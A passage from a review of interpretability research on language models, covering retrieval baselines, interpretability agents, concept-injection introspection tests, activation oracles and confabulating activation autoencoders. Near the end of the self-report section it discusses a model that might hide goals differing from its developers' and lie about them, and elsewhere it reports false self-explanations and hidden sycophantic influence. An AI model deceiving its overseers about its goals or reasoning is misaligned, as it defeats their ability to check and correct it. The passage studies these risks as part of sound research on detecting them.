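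The experiments also don't search the oracle's own training data, since HARP's database is a separate collection of documents. Similar scores don't show that the oracle works by retrieval, because different methods can produce similar scores. For named concepts and gender, HARP relied on probes built from new sentences, so those results provide little evidence about retrieval.

The strongest reply is that most of these tasks ask about a topic or a single attribute, where searching for similar text should work best. Balasubramanian and Feizi acknowledge that HARP's tools cannot express a concept that depends on several steps of computation or on a combination that no single direction isolates. A harder test for retrieval would be to ask which theorem a model will use next, as Bauer and colleagues did when training their improved oracles. Balasubramanian and Feizi describe their results as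 a lower bound on what retrieval can do, not an upper bound on trained methods.

None of this shows that current oracles do more than retrieve. Running a single search and having a small language model read the results takes little compute, and training a new verbalizer is not justified if it cannot beat that baseline. HARP, however, uses more compute per question because its agent may take up to 25 steps to list the concepts in one activation.

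### Translation errors

A program can correctly answer a question that the user did not ask. If someone asks, "What if they were twenty years older?" and TalkToModel sets everyone's age to 20 instead of adding 20, it will accurately report the model's predictions for patients of the wrong age.

The best language model tested by Slack and colleagues produced a command that exactly matched the right one for 76.8% of questions about diabetes, 66.4% about reoffending and 63.5% about credit. For questions that combined operations in ways absent from its training data, accuracy fell to between 24% and 51%. Current language models would probably do much better. In its reply, the system states the filters and changes it applied, so an attentive user could notice that it had set the age to 20.

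Users are less likely to notice a choice that the designers made for them. TalkToModel's language covers 30 of 31 typical questions that an earlier study collected from designers of AI products, partly because the system always translates "Why is the instance given this prediction?" as a request for the most important features. It would probably translate the family doctor's "Why do you think that?" the same way, whatever the doctor meant.

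The terms in a database can restrict a question in the same way. When Chouman and colleagues described GPT-2's heads by grammatical features such as parts of speech, retrieval found 3 of 16 reference heads. When they switched to features that interpretability researchers use, such as attention to the previous token, it found 13. HARP's probe for gender has a similar limitation. It measures the difference between sentences about "she" and "he", which need not match how a model represents its user's gender. The probe worked on the models tested, but the agent's choice of sentences partly determined what it measured.

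### Interpretation errors

An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even when the question and the result are both right. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA sometimes favoured evidence for its first idea or generalised from too few images. To reduce this, they let MAIA get image descriptions from a new instance of GPT-4V that had no access to the earlier experiments. They still recommend human supervision, and warn that MAIA's failure to find a problem is not evidence that there is none.

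An agent may also reach its conclusion without using the experiments it runs. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 tools for explaining the components of six circuits that human researchers had already studied. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations often agreed with the published ones. But the same model did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments.

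Haklay and colleagues found that Claude, when asked directly, could list from memory the heads in the circuit that answers "Mary", along with their published roles. It never mentioned recognising the task while it worked as an agent. The researchers then mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the agent's results. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled part exceeded 70%, and then it fell sharply. The agent therefore used the evidence, but memory may have helped it when the evidence was poor. Because of that possibility, Khan and colleagues left this circuit out of their benchmark.

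The published explanations can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the small language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An evaluation that treated the published label as correct would have counted the agent's finding as an error.

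## Asking a model to report on itself

Some researchers think the target model could be the best source of information about itself, because it already uses its internal vectors to compute its next word. A verbalizer has to learn what another network's vectors mean, and an agent has to work out from experiments what a component does. Barez and colleagues call this idea of self-knowledge the privileged access hypothesis. It holds that a language model, if asked in the right way, can draw on steps of its own computation that nobody could reliably recover by studying its behaviour.

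A model asked how it computed something may answer incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59. Supporters of self-report therefore want to train models to describe their computations correctly.

### Training a model to explain itself

Training requires correct answers, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, obtain from outside the model. An existing interpretability method answers a question about the target model, and a copy of that model, the explainer, learns to give the same answer when asked. They used three kinds of question:

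- **What does this feature respond to?** If a direction in the residual stream is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right answer is "city names". The explainer receives the direction as a vector in place of a word, and the correct answers are public labels for sparse autoencoder features.
- **What would happen if part of the computation changed?** The target completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace its activations at one token, in a quarter of the layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the output changes, and to what.
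- **Would the answer change without part of the input?** A multiple-choice question ends with "Hint: B". The researchers run it again without the hint, and the explainer has to predict the result.

To find out whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, they trained other models on the same answers:

| Question | Target model | Trained copy of the target | Trained different model | Untrained target |
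|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features (score out of 100) | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Changed activations (exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.0% |
| Removed hints (exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8.9% |

A larger explainer model did not do better. Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9 on Llama 3.1 8B's features, or 74.1 when it started with a learned translation between the two models' activations. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower.

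However, the feature results are weak evidence for self-access. Two close relatives of the target, Llama 3 8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1. An explainer apparently needs activations that resemble the target's but doesn't have to be the target itself. The task also supplies the vector from outside, as with an Activation Oracle, so it tests whether a model can read vectors in a familiar format rather than whether it can detect what it is computing.

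The question about hints is a better test because every explainer receives only text. The copy had its largest advantage on this question, but it may have succeeded by working out what it would answer without the hint. People can similarly predict their own vote by thinking about the candidates, without knowing anything about their brains.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests self-access more directly by adding a vector to a model's activations and asking whether the model notices. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey runs the model on "Tell me about bread", saves the activation just before the reply, and subtracts the average activation for the same request about other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asks whether it detects one and,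 if so, what it is about. Lindsey adds the vector to the activations starting just before this question and continuing until the end of the reply.

In one example, the vector represented text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before mentioning the concept and names the concept correctly. The report has to come first because a model that had already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own words.

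Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. They usually missed weak injections, while strong ones took over the reply. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

As a false-alarm control, Lindsey ran the same prompt without an injection, and over 100 trials none of the publicly released Claude models tested claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often, so the injection wasn't simply pushing it towards "yes".

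A "yes" in this test is strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials include an injection, and a model reports a fifth of those injections and never raises a false alarm, then 44% of the trials in which it answers "no" still include an injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for bread while the model processed the sentence, it more often answered that it had meant to say the word, and gave a reason. The answer therefore depended on the model's earlier activations, but the reason was made up.

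### Results from 2026

Several groups repeated the test on open models in 2026. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts. At the best layer for each model, Qwen3-235B reported 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B reported 31.7%, leaving out incoherent replies. Neither model reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of injected trials and Llama in at most 12.9%, and these are the figures to compare with Claude's 20%.

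Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. A correct name may come from the steering itself, which makes a model more likely to mention the injected concept whether or not it has detected anything.

Their controls were also less clean than Lindsey's. At one setting, Qwen under injection answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate for the real question at that setting, so a general tendency to answer yes explains only part of the result.

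*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Many features respond to the injection and together suppress other features that push the model towards answering "No". The version of Gemma without chat training answered "Yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. In another model, OLMo, the ability to tell whether there was an injection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

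Models also seem to detect more than they report. Removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% at one injection strength, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a model to detect injections. The model reported up to 95.5% of them and named 71.2% of concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms.

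A model's report on itself can also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an opening exchange and stopped before asking about them. The model gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3%. Adding a document about how models might access their earlier states raised this to 39.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. Even without the document, the model's later layers contained a clear signal, which the last few layers weakened. But a similar document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so an auditor can't rely on the same wording for every model.

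### The argument for self-access

A model's internal state contains information that its text does not, but much of what a model reports about itself could still be inferred from the conversation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a study in which a model saw sentences labelled according to its own activations and learned to label new ones. A simple classifier did at least as well using only the word vectors, before the model had processed them. When the researchers made the labels arbitrary, the model's accuracy fell to nearly what it would get by always choosing the most common label. Injecting a concept avoids this problem because the prompt contains no trace of it. But verbalizers and probes can also read the internal state, so access to it gives the model an advantage only over observers who are limited to its text.

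The next premise is that the model uses this information when it generates text about itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a supporting experiment by Binder and colleagues. A model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations predicted it more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour.

The objection is that a model may predict itself well only because no other model resembles it so closely. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues found that, after accounting for similarity between models, a model's judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. Barez and colleagues add that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they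 predict that of other models. In contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations help predict its behaviour better than other models' explanations do. But those models all came from other families, so similarity could also account for this advantage.

Injection tests don't depend on comparing models, but Singh and colleagues question what they detect. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states, and that a program could report an injection without doing so, by checking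 whether some internal value crossed a threshold. Such a program could still be useful to someone who only wants a warning. The confusion with ordinary prompts is a bigger practical problem, because the user can't tell whether the warning is about an injection or the prompt.

Training may teach a model to give the expected answers without using the internal state they describe, even though supporters assume it can make self-reports accurate. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found this problem after ordinary fine-tuning and reduced it by changing the relevant signal during training so that the report had to change with it.

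*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that trained explanations can be more than imitation. Suppose a model answers A with a hint and B without it, and is trained to say that removing the hint changes its answer to B. The training also alters its behaviour slightly, and it now answers B either way. A model that had only memorised the training explanations would still say that the answer changes. Guo and colleagues tested models on new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. The explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals, although the model had never been trained on explanations of that behaviour.

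The effect depended on an added training term that kept the model's answers close to the original ones. Without it, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Changes to the activations that altered the answer tended to alter the explanation in the same direction when the term was included (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without it). This suggests that the answer and the explanation share some computation, though Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model is aware of its own thinking.

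The way a model speaks can also keep it from reporting accurately. In Gemma, adding a single trained vector on every run raised detection of new injected concepts by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* attributes the gain mainly to a more assertive style of reporting. The model could already detect many of these injections but tended to deny them.

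Finally, the argument depends on a model reporting what it finds. Gemma's denials probably come from training that taught it to disclaim having thoughts, but a model could also misreport deliberately. Lindsey warns that a model with good access to its own internal states might recognise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide the difference. Interpretability's main job might then be to build lie detectors for self-reports. Li and colleagues also recommend checking self-explanations against experiments when the stakes are high.

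Training on questions with known answers does not remove this risk. A model could describe its features for "city names" correctly every time, because researchers can check those answers, and still lie about a goal they cannot check.

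## Does the answer come from the network's state or from the input text?

Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned language models on facts about invented people whose details don't fit their names, such as Ahmed Hassan, who comes from Italy and whose favourite food is jollof rice. A user could give one of these models the sentence "My name is Ahmed Hassan" and ask a verbalizer, which receives only the model's activations, where this person comes from.

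An answer of "Italy" would suggest that the verbalizer had extracted something the target model learned. But the verbalizer might instead recover the name from the activations and guess "Egypt" from it, as many people would. That guess is wrong here, but if the facts had happened to fit the name, it would have been right, and the user couldn't have known that the verbalizer had recovered only part of the target's input.

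### Three possible sources

A verbalizer can base its answer on the target's internal state, on input text it recovers from the activations (text inversion), or on its own knowledge. Answering from recovered text often requires that knowledge too, for example to link the name "Ahmed Hassan" to Egypt. If the question gives enough away, the verbalizer can answer from its own knowledge without using the activations.

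*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalizers provide privileged information, meaning information that nobody could get just by prompting the target. (This is a different Li from the one whose group trained models to explain their own computations.) Hassan's origin isn't privileged in this strict sense, because the fine-tuned model will usually state it when asked. It is still useful in a test, because the researchers know the right answer and the verbalizer can't get it from the sentence.

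The activations h depend on the text x and the target model M:

h = M(x).

For a given target model, the input text completely determines the activations, so anything they reveal beyond the text must be about the model, such as a fact stored in its weights or the way it processes the text. An answer is evidence about the target model only if a different model, given the same text, could have led to a different answer. The cleanest test changes the target model and keeps the text, question and verbalizer the same. Early tests of verbalizers mostly used one target model and many texts.

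### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues reused the six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency, on which the LatentQA verbalizer had originally scored 70%. They compared verbalizers with a plain copy of the model that read the text and the question but received no activations. The average scores were:

| Model | LatentQA verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
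| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, access to the activations gave no advantage. Llama's verbalizer beat the text-only copy by seven or eight percentage points on the two questions about athletes, but lost by 13 points on the question about which country a food comes from. The text-only copy was also at a disadvantage, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and models without the verbalizer's training tend to take longer to give the answer.

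These scores show that a good result on the six questions is no evidence of privileged information, but they don't show that the verbalizer was using the text, which it never received directly. To test whether it could have been, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave the reconstructions and the questions to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama again averaged 0.64 when the reconstructions were made from every token's activations. Reconstructions made from only one token's activation were poorer, and answers based on them matched Patchscopes on about half of the questions.

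Text inversion is therefore possible and would be enough to explain the scores. Testing whether verbalizers actually rely on it requires facts that are not in the input text.

### Facts about invented people

Li and colleagues created the PersonaQA dataset for this purpose. Each invented person has a home country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. In the first version, these details fit the person's name. The second version, PersonaQA-Shuffled, mixes them up between people. In the third, PersonaQA-Fantasy, the people and their attributes are both made up, so only a model trained on this data could have learned them. The researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of these people and interviews with them, and checked that the models had learned the made-up facts.

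When the details fitted the names, the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the details were shuffled. On PersonaQA-Fantasy, which uses made-up details, both the verbalizer and Patchscopes scored zero for every attribute. On the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers agreed better with the original details than with the shuffled ones the target had learned, so for Hassan it would have been more likely to say "Egypt" than "Italy".

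The zeros are less conclusive than they look, because a verbalizer can only name a made-up country by producing a word it has never seen. It could fail even if it had detected that the target associates the person with a particular place. Li and colleagues therefore taught the verbalizer the made-up facts as well, using a larger set of people and no more than ten possible answers per attribute. Its accuracy rose to between 15% and 33%, depending on the attribute, compared with 18% to 38% for a linear probe trained on the target's activations.

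Li and colleagues then ran the reverse test, using a verbalizer that had learned the made-up facts to read the activations of an ordinary Llama that had not. They argue that a faithful verbalizer should score zero here, because the target model does not contain those facts. The verbalizer they tested scored between 12% and 45%.

A verbalizer that guesses among ten familiar answers will be right about 10% of the time even if the target has not learned the facts, so zero is too strict a standard. But averaged over the six attributes, the verbalizer was right 27% of the time when the target had not learned the facts and 24% when it had. The target's knowledge seems to have made no difference, which is hard to explain if the verbalizer was reading that knowledge.

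### Knowledge that exists only in the weights

Karvonen and colleagues replied with Activation Oracles, which they had trained on more varied data. They tested them on their own version of PersonaQA-Shuffled, which covers 100 people. They chose this version because the names give no clue to the answers, which are still ordinary words. Each target model processed "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle then answered open-ended questions about that person.

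For the three open models, accuracy was about 5% without training and about 14% with the full training data. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model. Karvonen and colleagues also argue that nobody knows how high a score is possible. In the related experiment by Li and colleagues, a probe trained directly on the activations averaged only 25%. The targets' own knowledge was also fragile. They answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would give 50%. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the targets did.

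The 14% is weak evidence. Shuffling breaks the link between names and attributes but doesn't change how common each attribute is. If ten of the hundred people liked football best, an oracle that always answered "football" would be right 10% of the time on that question. Many attributes belong to only three to five people, so guessing can't easily account for the whole score. But some of the improvement over the untrained model could come from learning to give short, likely answers. A better comparison would give the oracle activations from the original model, which has never learned anything about Hassan.

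The Taboo test is a better answer to Li and colleagues because its 20 targets have different secret words, none of which appear in the prompt. An oracle that relied only on the prompt and its own knowledge couldn't tell the targets apart. On average, it would be right for at most one target in 20, or 5%, whether it always guessed the same word or varied its guesses at random. The actual oracle was right 21% of the time, so at least some of its correct answers must have come from differences between the targets' activations.

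*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides even clearer evidence that the answer depends on the network's state. The researchers fine-tuned four models to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", producing three variants of each model. They then used the original model's autoencoder, without retraining it, to describe each variant's activations at every token. When the variants received the same prompts, the descriptions contained a variant's own secret word at 12% to 25% of tokens and another variant's word at no more than 2.8%. The text and the verbalizer were identical, so only the change in the target model can explain the difference.

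These results show that verbalizers can convey more than the input text and their own knowledge. The earlier benchmarks still can't show this, because a model without access to activations could pass them. Taboo is also an easy case, because fine-tuning has made a single word important throughout the conversation, and HARP's database search did almost as well on it as an oracle.

### The same words after different text

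An auditor who has only one version of a model can't run this kind of comparison. The next best option is to find the same words in two conversations with different earlier text and give the verbalizer only the activations from those words. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (ICML 2026) used this method and several others to test the released oracles for Qwen3 models.

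In one test, the target worked on problems that either included all the necessary information or left some out. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and another gave only the area of its floor. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in the target's reasoning about either version. The oracle classified both versions the same way for 53 of the 54 phrases. It never identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of cases where nothing was.

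The oracle clearly failed to give useful answers, but the cause may not be text inversion. Bauer and colleagues included the task in AObench but warned that it may be impossible, because the target model often doesn't detect that anything is missing. If the model's activations contain no sign of the gap, no method of reading them could find it.

Another test examined whether the oracle could detect a user's hidden influence on a model's answer. The researchers chose questions where Qwen3-32B switched its answer from A to B after the user expressed a preference, and where its written reasoning defended B without mentioning the user. The oracle distinguished these cases from ones without the user's hint with an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe reached 0.77, but this is probably too high because it was measured on the probe's own training data. With only ten prompts of each kind,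 the oracle's score could reflect either guessing or moderately good detection. Bauer and colleagues reported 0.83 for sycophancy using questions from the same source, so the evidence is also mixed.

The arithmetic results were worse. The target had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer from activations before the target gave it. The oracle kept producing the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369.

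The researchers also asked the oracle why a model was about to backtrack during a calculation, using only a few tokens around the word "Wait". About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. They then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300.

That 5% could still include text inversion. In a follow-up, the researchers changed the earlier reasoning but kept the words around "Wait" the same. In one example, the target used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and in the edited version it checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer correctly changed from algebraic identities to the units digit. But "units digit" appeared just before the words whose activations the oracle received, and every correct change across the 15 edited examples repeated a nearby keyword.

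The method is limited because attention brings information from earlier tokens into later ones, so a verbalizer may be able to recover text that comes before the words it was given. If its answer stays the same when the earlier text changes, it has missed the difference, but if its answer changes, it may only have recovered the earlier text. The AObench test that uses identical words after different text has the same limit.

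Giving an oracle activations from more tokens makes it harder to rule out that its answer comes from the input text, because those activations contain more of the text as well as more of the model's reasoning. The original oracle needed activations from about 20 tokens to explain a change of mind as well as Qwen3-8B did from the full text.

### Facts the oracle already knew

The critique's last case study concerns the verbalizer's own knowledge. Qwen3-32B has learned facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The researchers asked an oracle whether the model was hiding information, and the oracle often supplied the facts.

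However, the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it had learned the same facts. An ordinary copy of Qwen given the conversation as text did about as well on most prompts, and gave more detail on two of the three subjects. The oracle revealed the censored facts even more readily when it was given no activations. The researchers suggest that training the oracle to answer questions about hidden information had partly removed its own censorship. An auditor who saw only the oracle's answer would probably have taken it as evidence of the target's internal state.

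### Results in the oracles' favour

The same study found tasks on which the oracles did better than a language model given only text. When choosing between four possible reasons for a change of mind, the oracle was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the words around "Wait". But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

The oracle was also better at predicting neighbouring tokens in the target's reasoning. On a measure combining precision and recall, it scored 38% for the following tokens and 45% for the preceding ones, while a language model that saw the same words as text scored 30% and 20%. The gain was larger for preceding tokens, and recovering those is text inversion.

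The steering result is more convincing. The researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to the target's activations, which left its output almost unchanged. A language model that read only the output did not detect a shift, but the oracle did. As in the Taboo test, the computation differed even though the text was nearly the same, so text inversion is an unlikely explanation.

Natural language autoencoders have also had mixed results against methods that read only the text. Bazzani and Mossing ran their own tests on essays, blogs and books, and they cite a separate study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues on predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In that study, several methods that read activations, including these autoencoders, did no better than a method that read only the transcript.

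### Reading an image before it forms

Image generators allow a different kind of test, because many details of the finished image are not in the prompt. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over a series of steps, and early in the process these details are not yet visible either. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about the finished image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through generation.

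The researchers generated 500,000 images and about 2.5 million questions and answers. Some questions were about details in the prompt, and others about details the prompt left open. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, a question might be what colour the letter is, with the answer "dark green". They discarded questions that a language model could answer confidently and correctly without seeing the prompt or the image.

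The comparison was with an 11-billion-parameter vision model that saw the image as it would look if decoded at the same step. These are the results at step 6 of 28:

| Reader | Details in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Verbalizer with activations from other images | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision model shown the partly formed image | 24.0% | 43.5% |
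| Verbalizer with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The verbalizer could guess more than a third of the open details without any activations, so only about 30 points of its 66.6% score come from the activations. Its answers about details in the prompt could come from text inversion, because models given the prompt itself answered 80% to 90% of those questions correctly.

Text inversion doesn't explain the scores in the other column. Yamamoto and colleagues also gave the prompt to a language model, and gave both the prompt and the partly formed image to the vision model. Both models did worse than the verbalizer on the open details at every step tested. The verbalizer's own knowledge probably doesn't explain the scores either, because the verbalizer scored much lower when given the wrong activations.

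The comparison with the vision model is less even because the verbalizer had trained on millions of questions like those in the test, while the vision model had no special training on blurred, half-formed images. This difference in training may explain some of the 23-point gap, and fine-tuning the vision model on the same questions would show how much. The study also covers only one diffusion model, with one training run for each step. Language models graded the answers, though two graders agreed on at least 90% of the verbalizer's.

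Yamamoto and colleagues also used the verbalizer to change the images. They trained small adjustments to the diffusion model that made the verbalizer give a chosen answer, such as "Pencil" to a question about the medium. When they tightly limited how much the image could change overall, the finished image had the intended attribute 41% of the time, compared with 16% when they used the vision model instead of the verbalizer. A verbalizer that had learned only accidental patterns in the activations would probably not have worked this well.

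Li and colleagues had less success when they trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. Its accuracy on the six kinds of factual question ranged from 0% to 20%. A verbalizer from a different model family is useful for this research because it is less likely to share the target's knowledge, but it has to learn to read unfamiliar vectors. Yamamoto and colleagues trained an extra module to translate the image model's activations, and used far more training examples than the original LatentQA dataset contains.

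### The baselines a convincing test needs

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends two standard checks for future tests, tasks on which text inversion can't help and a trial without activations. The other studies suggest several more:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A capable model reads the full text and answers the same question | Whether the text already gives the answer |
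| The verbalizer receives no activations, or activations from another input | How much it can guess or already knows |
| The same words follow different earlier text | Whether the answer depends on more than the nearby words |
| Different targets process the same full text | Whether the answer depends on the target |
| A probe reads the same activations | Whether the information is there to find |

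The model that answers from the text should be as capable as possible. If it is only as capable as the target, the verbalizer may score higher by reporting something that a better reader would have noticed in the text. The text-reading model should also have had similar practice with the questions. Otherwise, the verbalizer may score higher because it has learned what kind of answer the test expects.

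Comparing a verbalizer with a probe helps to interpret the verbalizer's failures. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* points out that an activation can contain a concept that an oracle cannot put into words. If a probe finds the information and the verbalizer doesn't, the failure is in the verbalizer. If neither finds it, the target network may not have represented it at all.

The most informative comparison changes the target model and keeps the text the same, but it normally requires fine-tuning several models. For ordinary models, Li and colleagues suggest instead collecting questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently when given the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it probably used information from them. This test only works if the two models have different knowledge, and an Activation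 Oracle normally starts as a copy of its target.

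## How often are the answers false, and can a user tell?

An answer can come from the target model's activations and still be false. In one example from the critique of the released oracles, the target was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, with several of them identical. The oracle correctly mentioned arrangements but then described the letters in BANANA, which had nothing to do with the problem.

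Besides giving false answers, an oracle can give true ones that are too vague to help, such as "the model was thinking about mathematics." It can also change its answer when the user rewords the question, or state a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. Researchers have to measure these faults separately because reducing one can make another worse. For example, when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims throughout an autoencoder's training, its descriptions became vague.

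### False, vague and reworded answers from oracles

In the same critique, Claude Opus judged 38 of 77 oracle answers (49.4%) vague or generic. The questions covered 33 problems in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic. The figure is approximate because the researchers who later built improved oracles found that language models were unreliable judges of vagueness.

The clearest errors were in the arithmetic test, where the oracle kept repeating a few numbers. Nobody checked whether the oracle ranked the right number second or third. If it did, the fault might be easier to correct.

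The wording of a question also affects how well the oracles score. The 10-point swings that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw in their own oracles' scores came from simple changes, such as replacing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. The effect can be larger with yes-or-no questions. The builders of the improved oracles report that adding "somewhat" to a question about sycophancy can easily shift accuracy by 20 points.

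Part of that shift comes from how people score the answers. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when the target is sycophantic and 0.2 when it isn't. It answers "no" every time, so it is right on half of an evenly split test. If adding "somewhat" to the question raises both probabilities by 0.2, they become 0.6 and 0.4, and every answer is right. The oracle distinguishes the two cases equally well with either wording, so its AUROC would be the same. Scoring by AUROC therefore avoids this problem for yes-or-no questions, but not for open-ended ones.

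Oracles' fabrications also contain no sign of doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, and its answer was that users had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" to be memorable. The researchers find such fabrications harder to recognise than an autoencoder's, because the oracle can fit them to the question.

An oracle's error rate depends on the question. On open-ended questions that asked for a secret word, four oracles were wrong between 57% and 78% of the time.

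### False claims in autoencoders' descriptions

Autoencoders' descriptions contain many claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract these claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and judge whether the text supported each one. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that does not appear in the text.

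The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. This surprised the researchers because they had found that deleting true claims damages reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggested that training might favour true claims.

Later results are worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The wrong names seem to contain parts of the right one, which may be enough to help the reconstructor.

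Over the same period, the descriptions became more useful for distinguishing similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Training can therefore add both information and unsupported claims to the descriptions at the same time.

Lek and colleagues suspect that the reward is too narrow. An ordinary reconstructor produces a single estimate of the activation, and the best estimate depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this to "east or west" is informative, but east and west average to zero, so the best estimate is no better than it would be without the description.

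Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, "east or west" tells the reconstructor to choose east. The table gives the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support:

| Target model | Anthropic's released autoencoder | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
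|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

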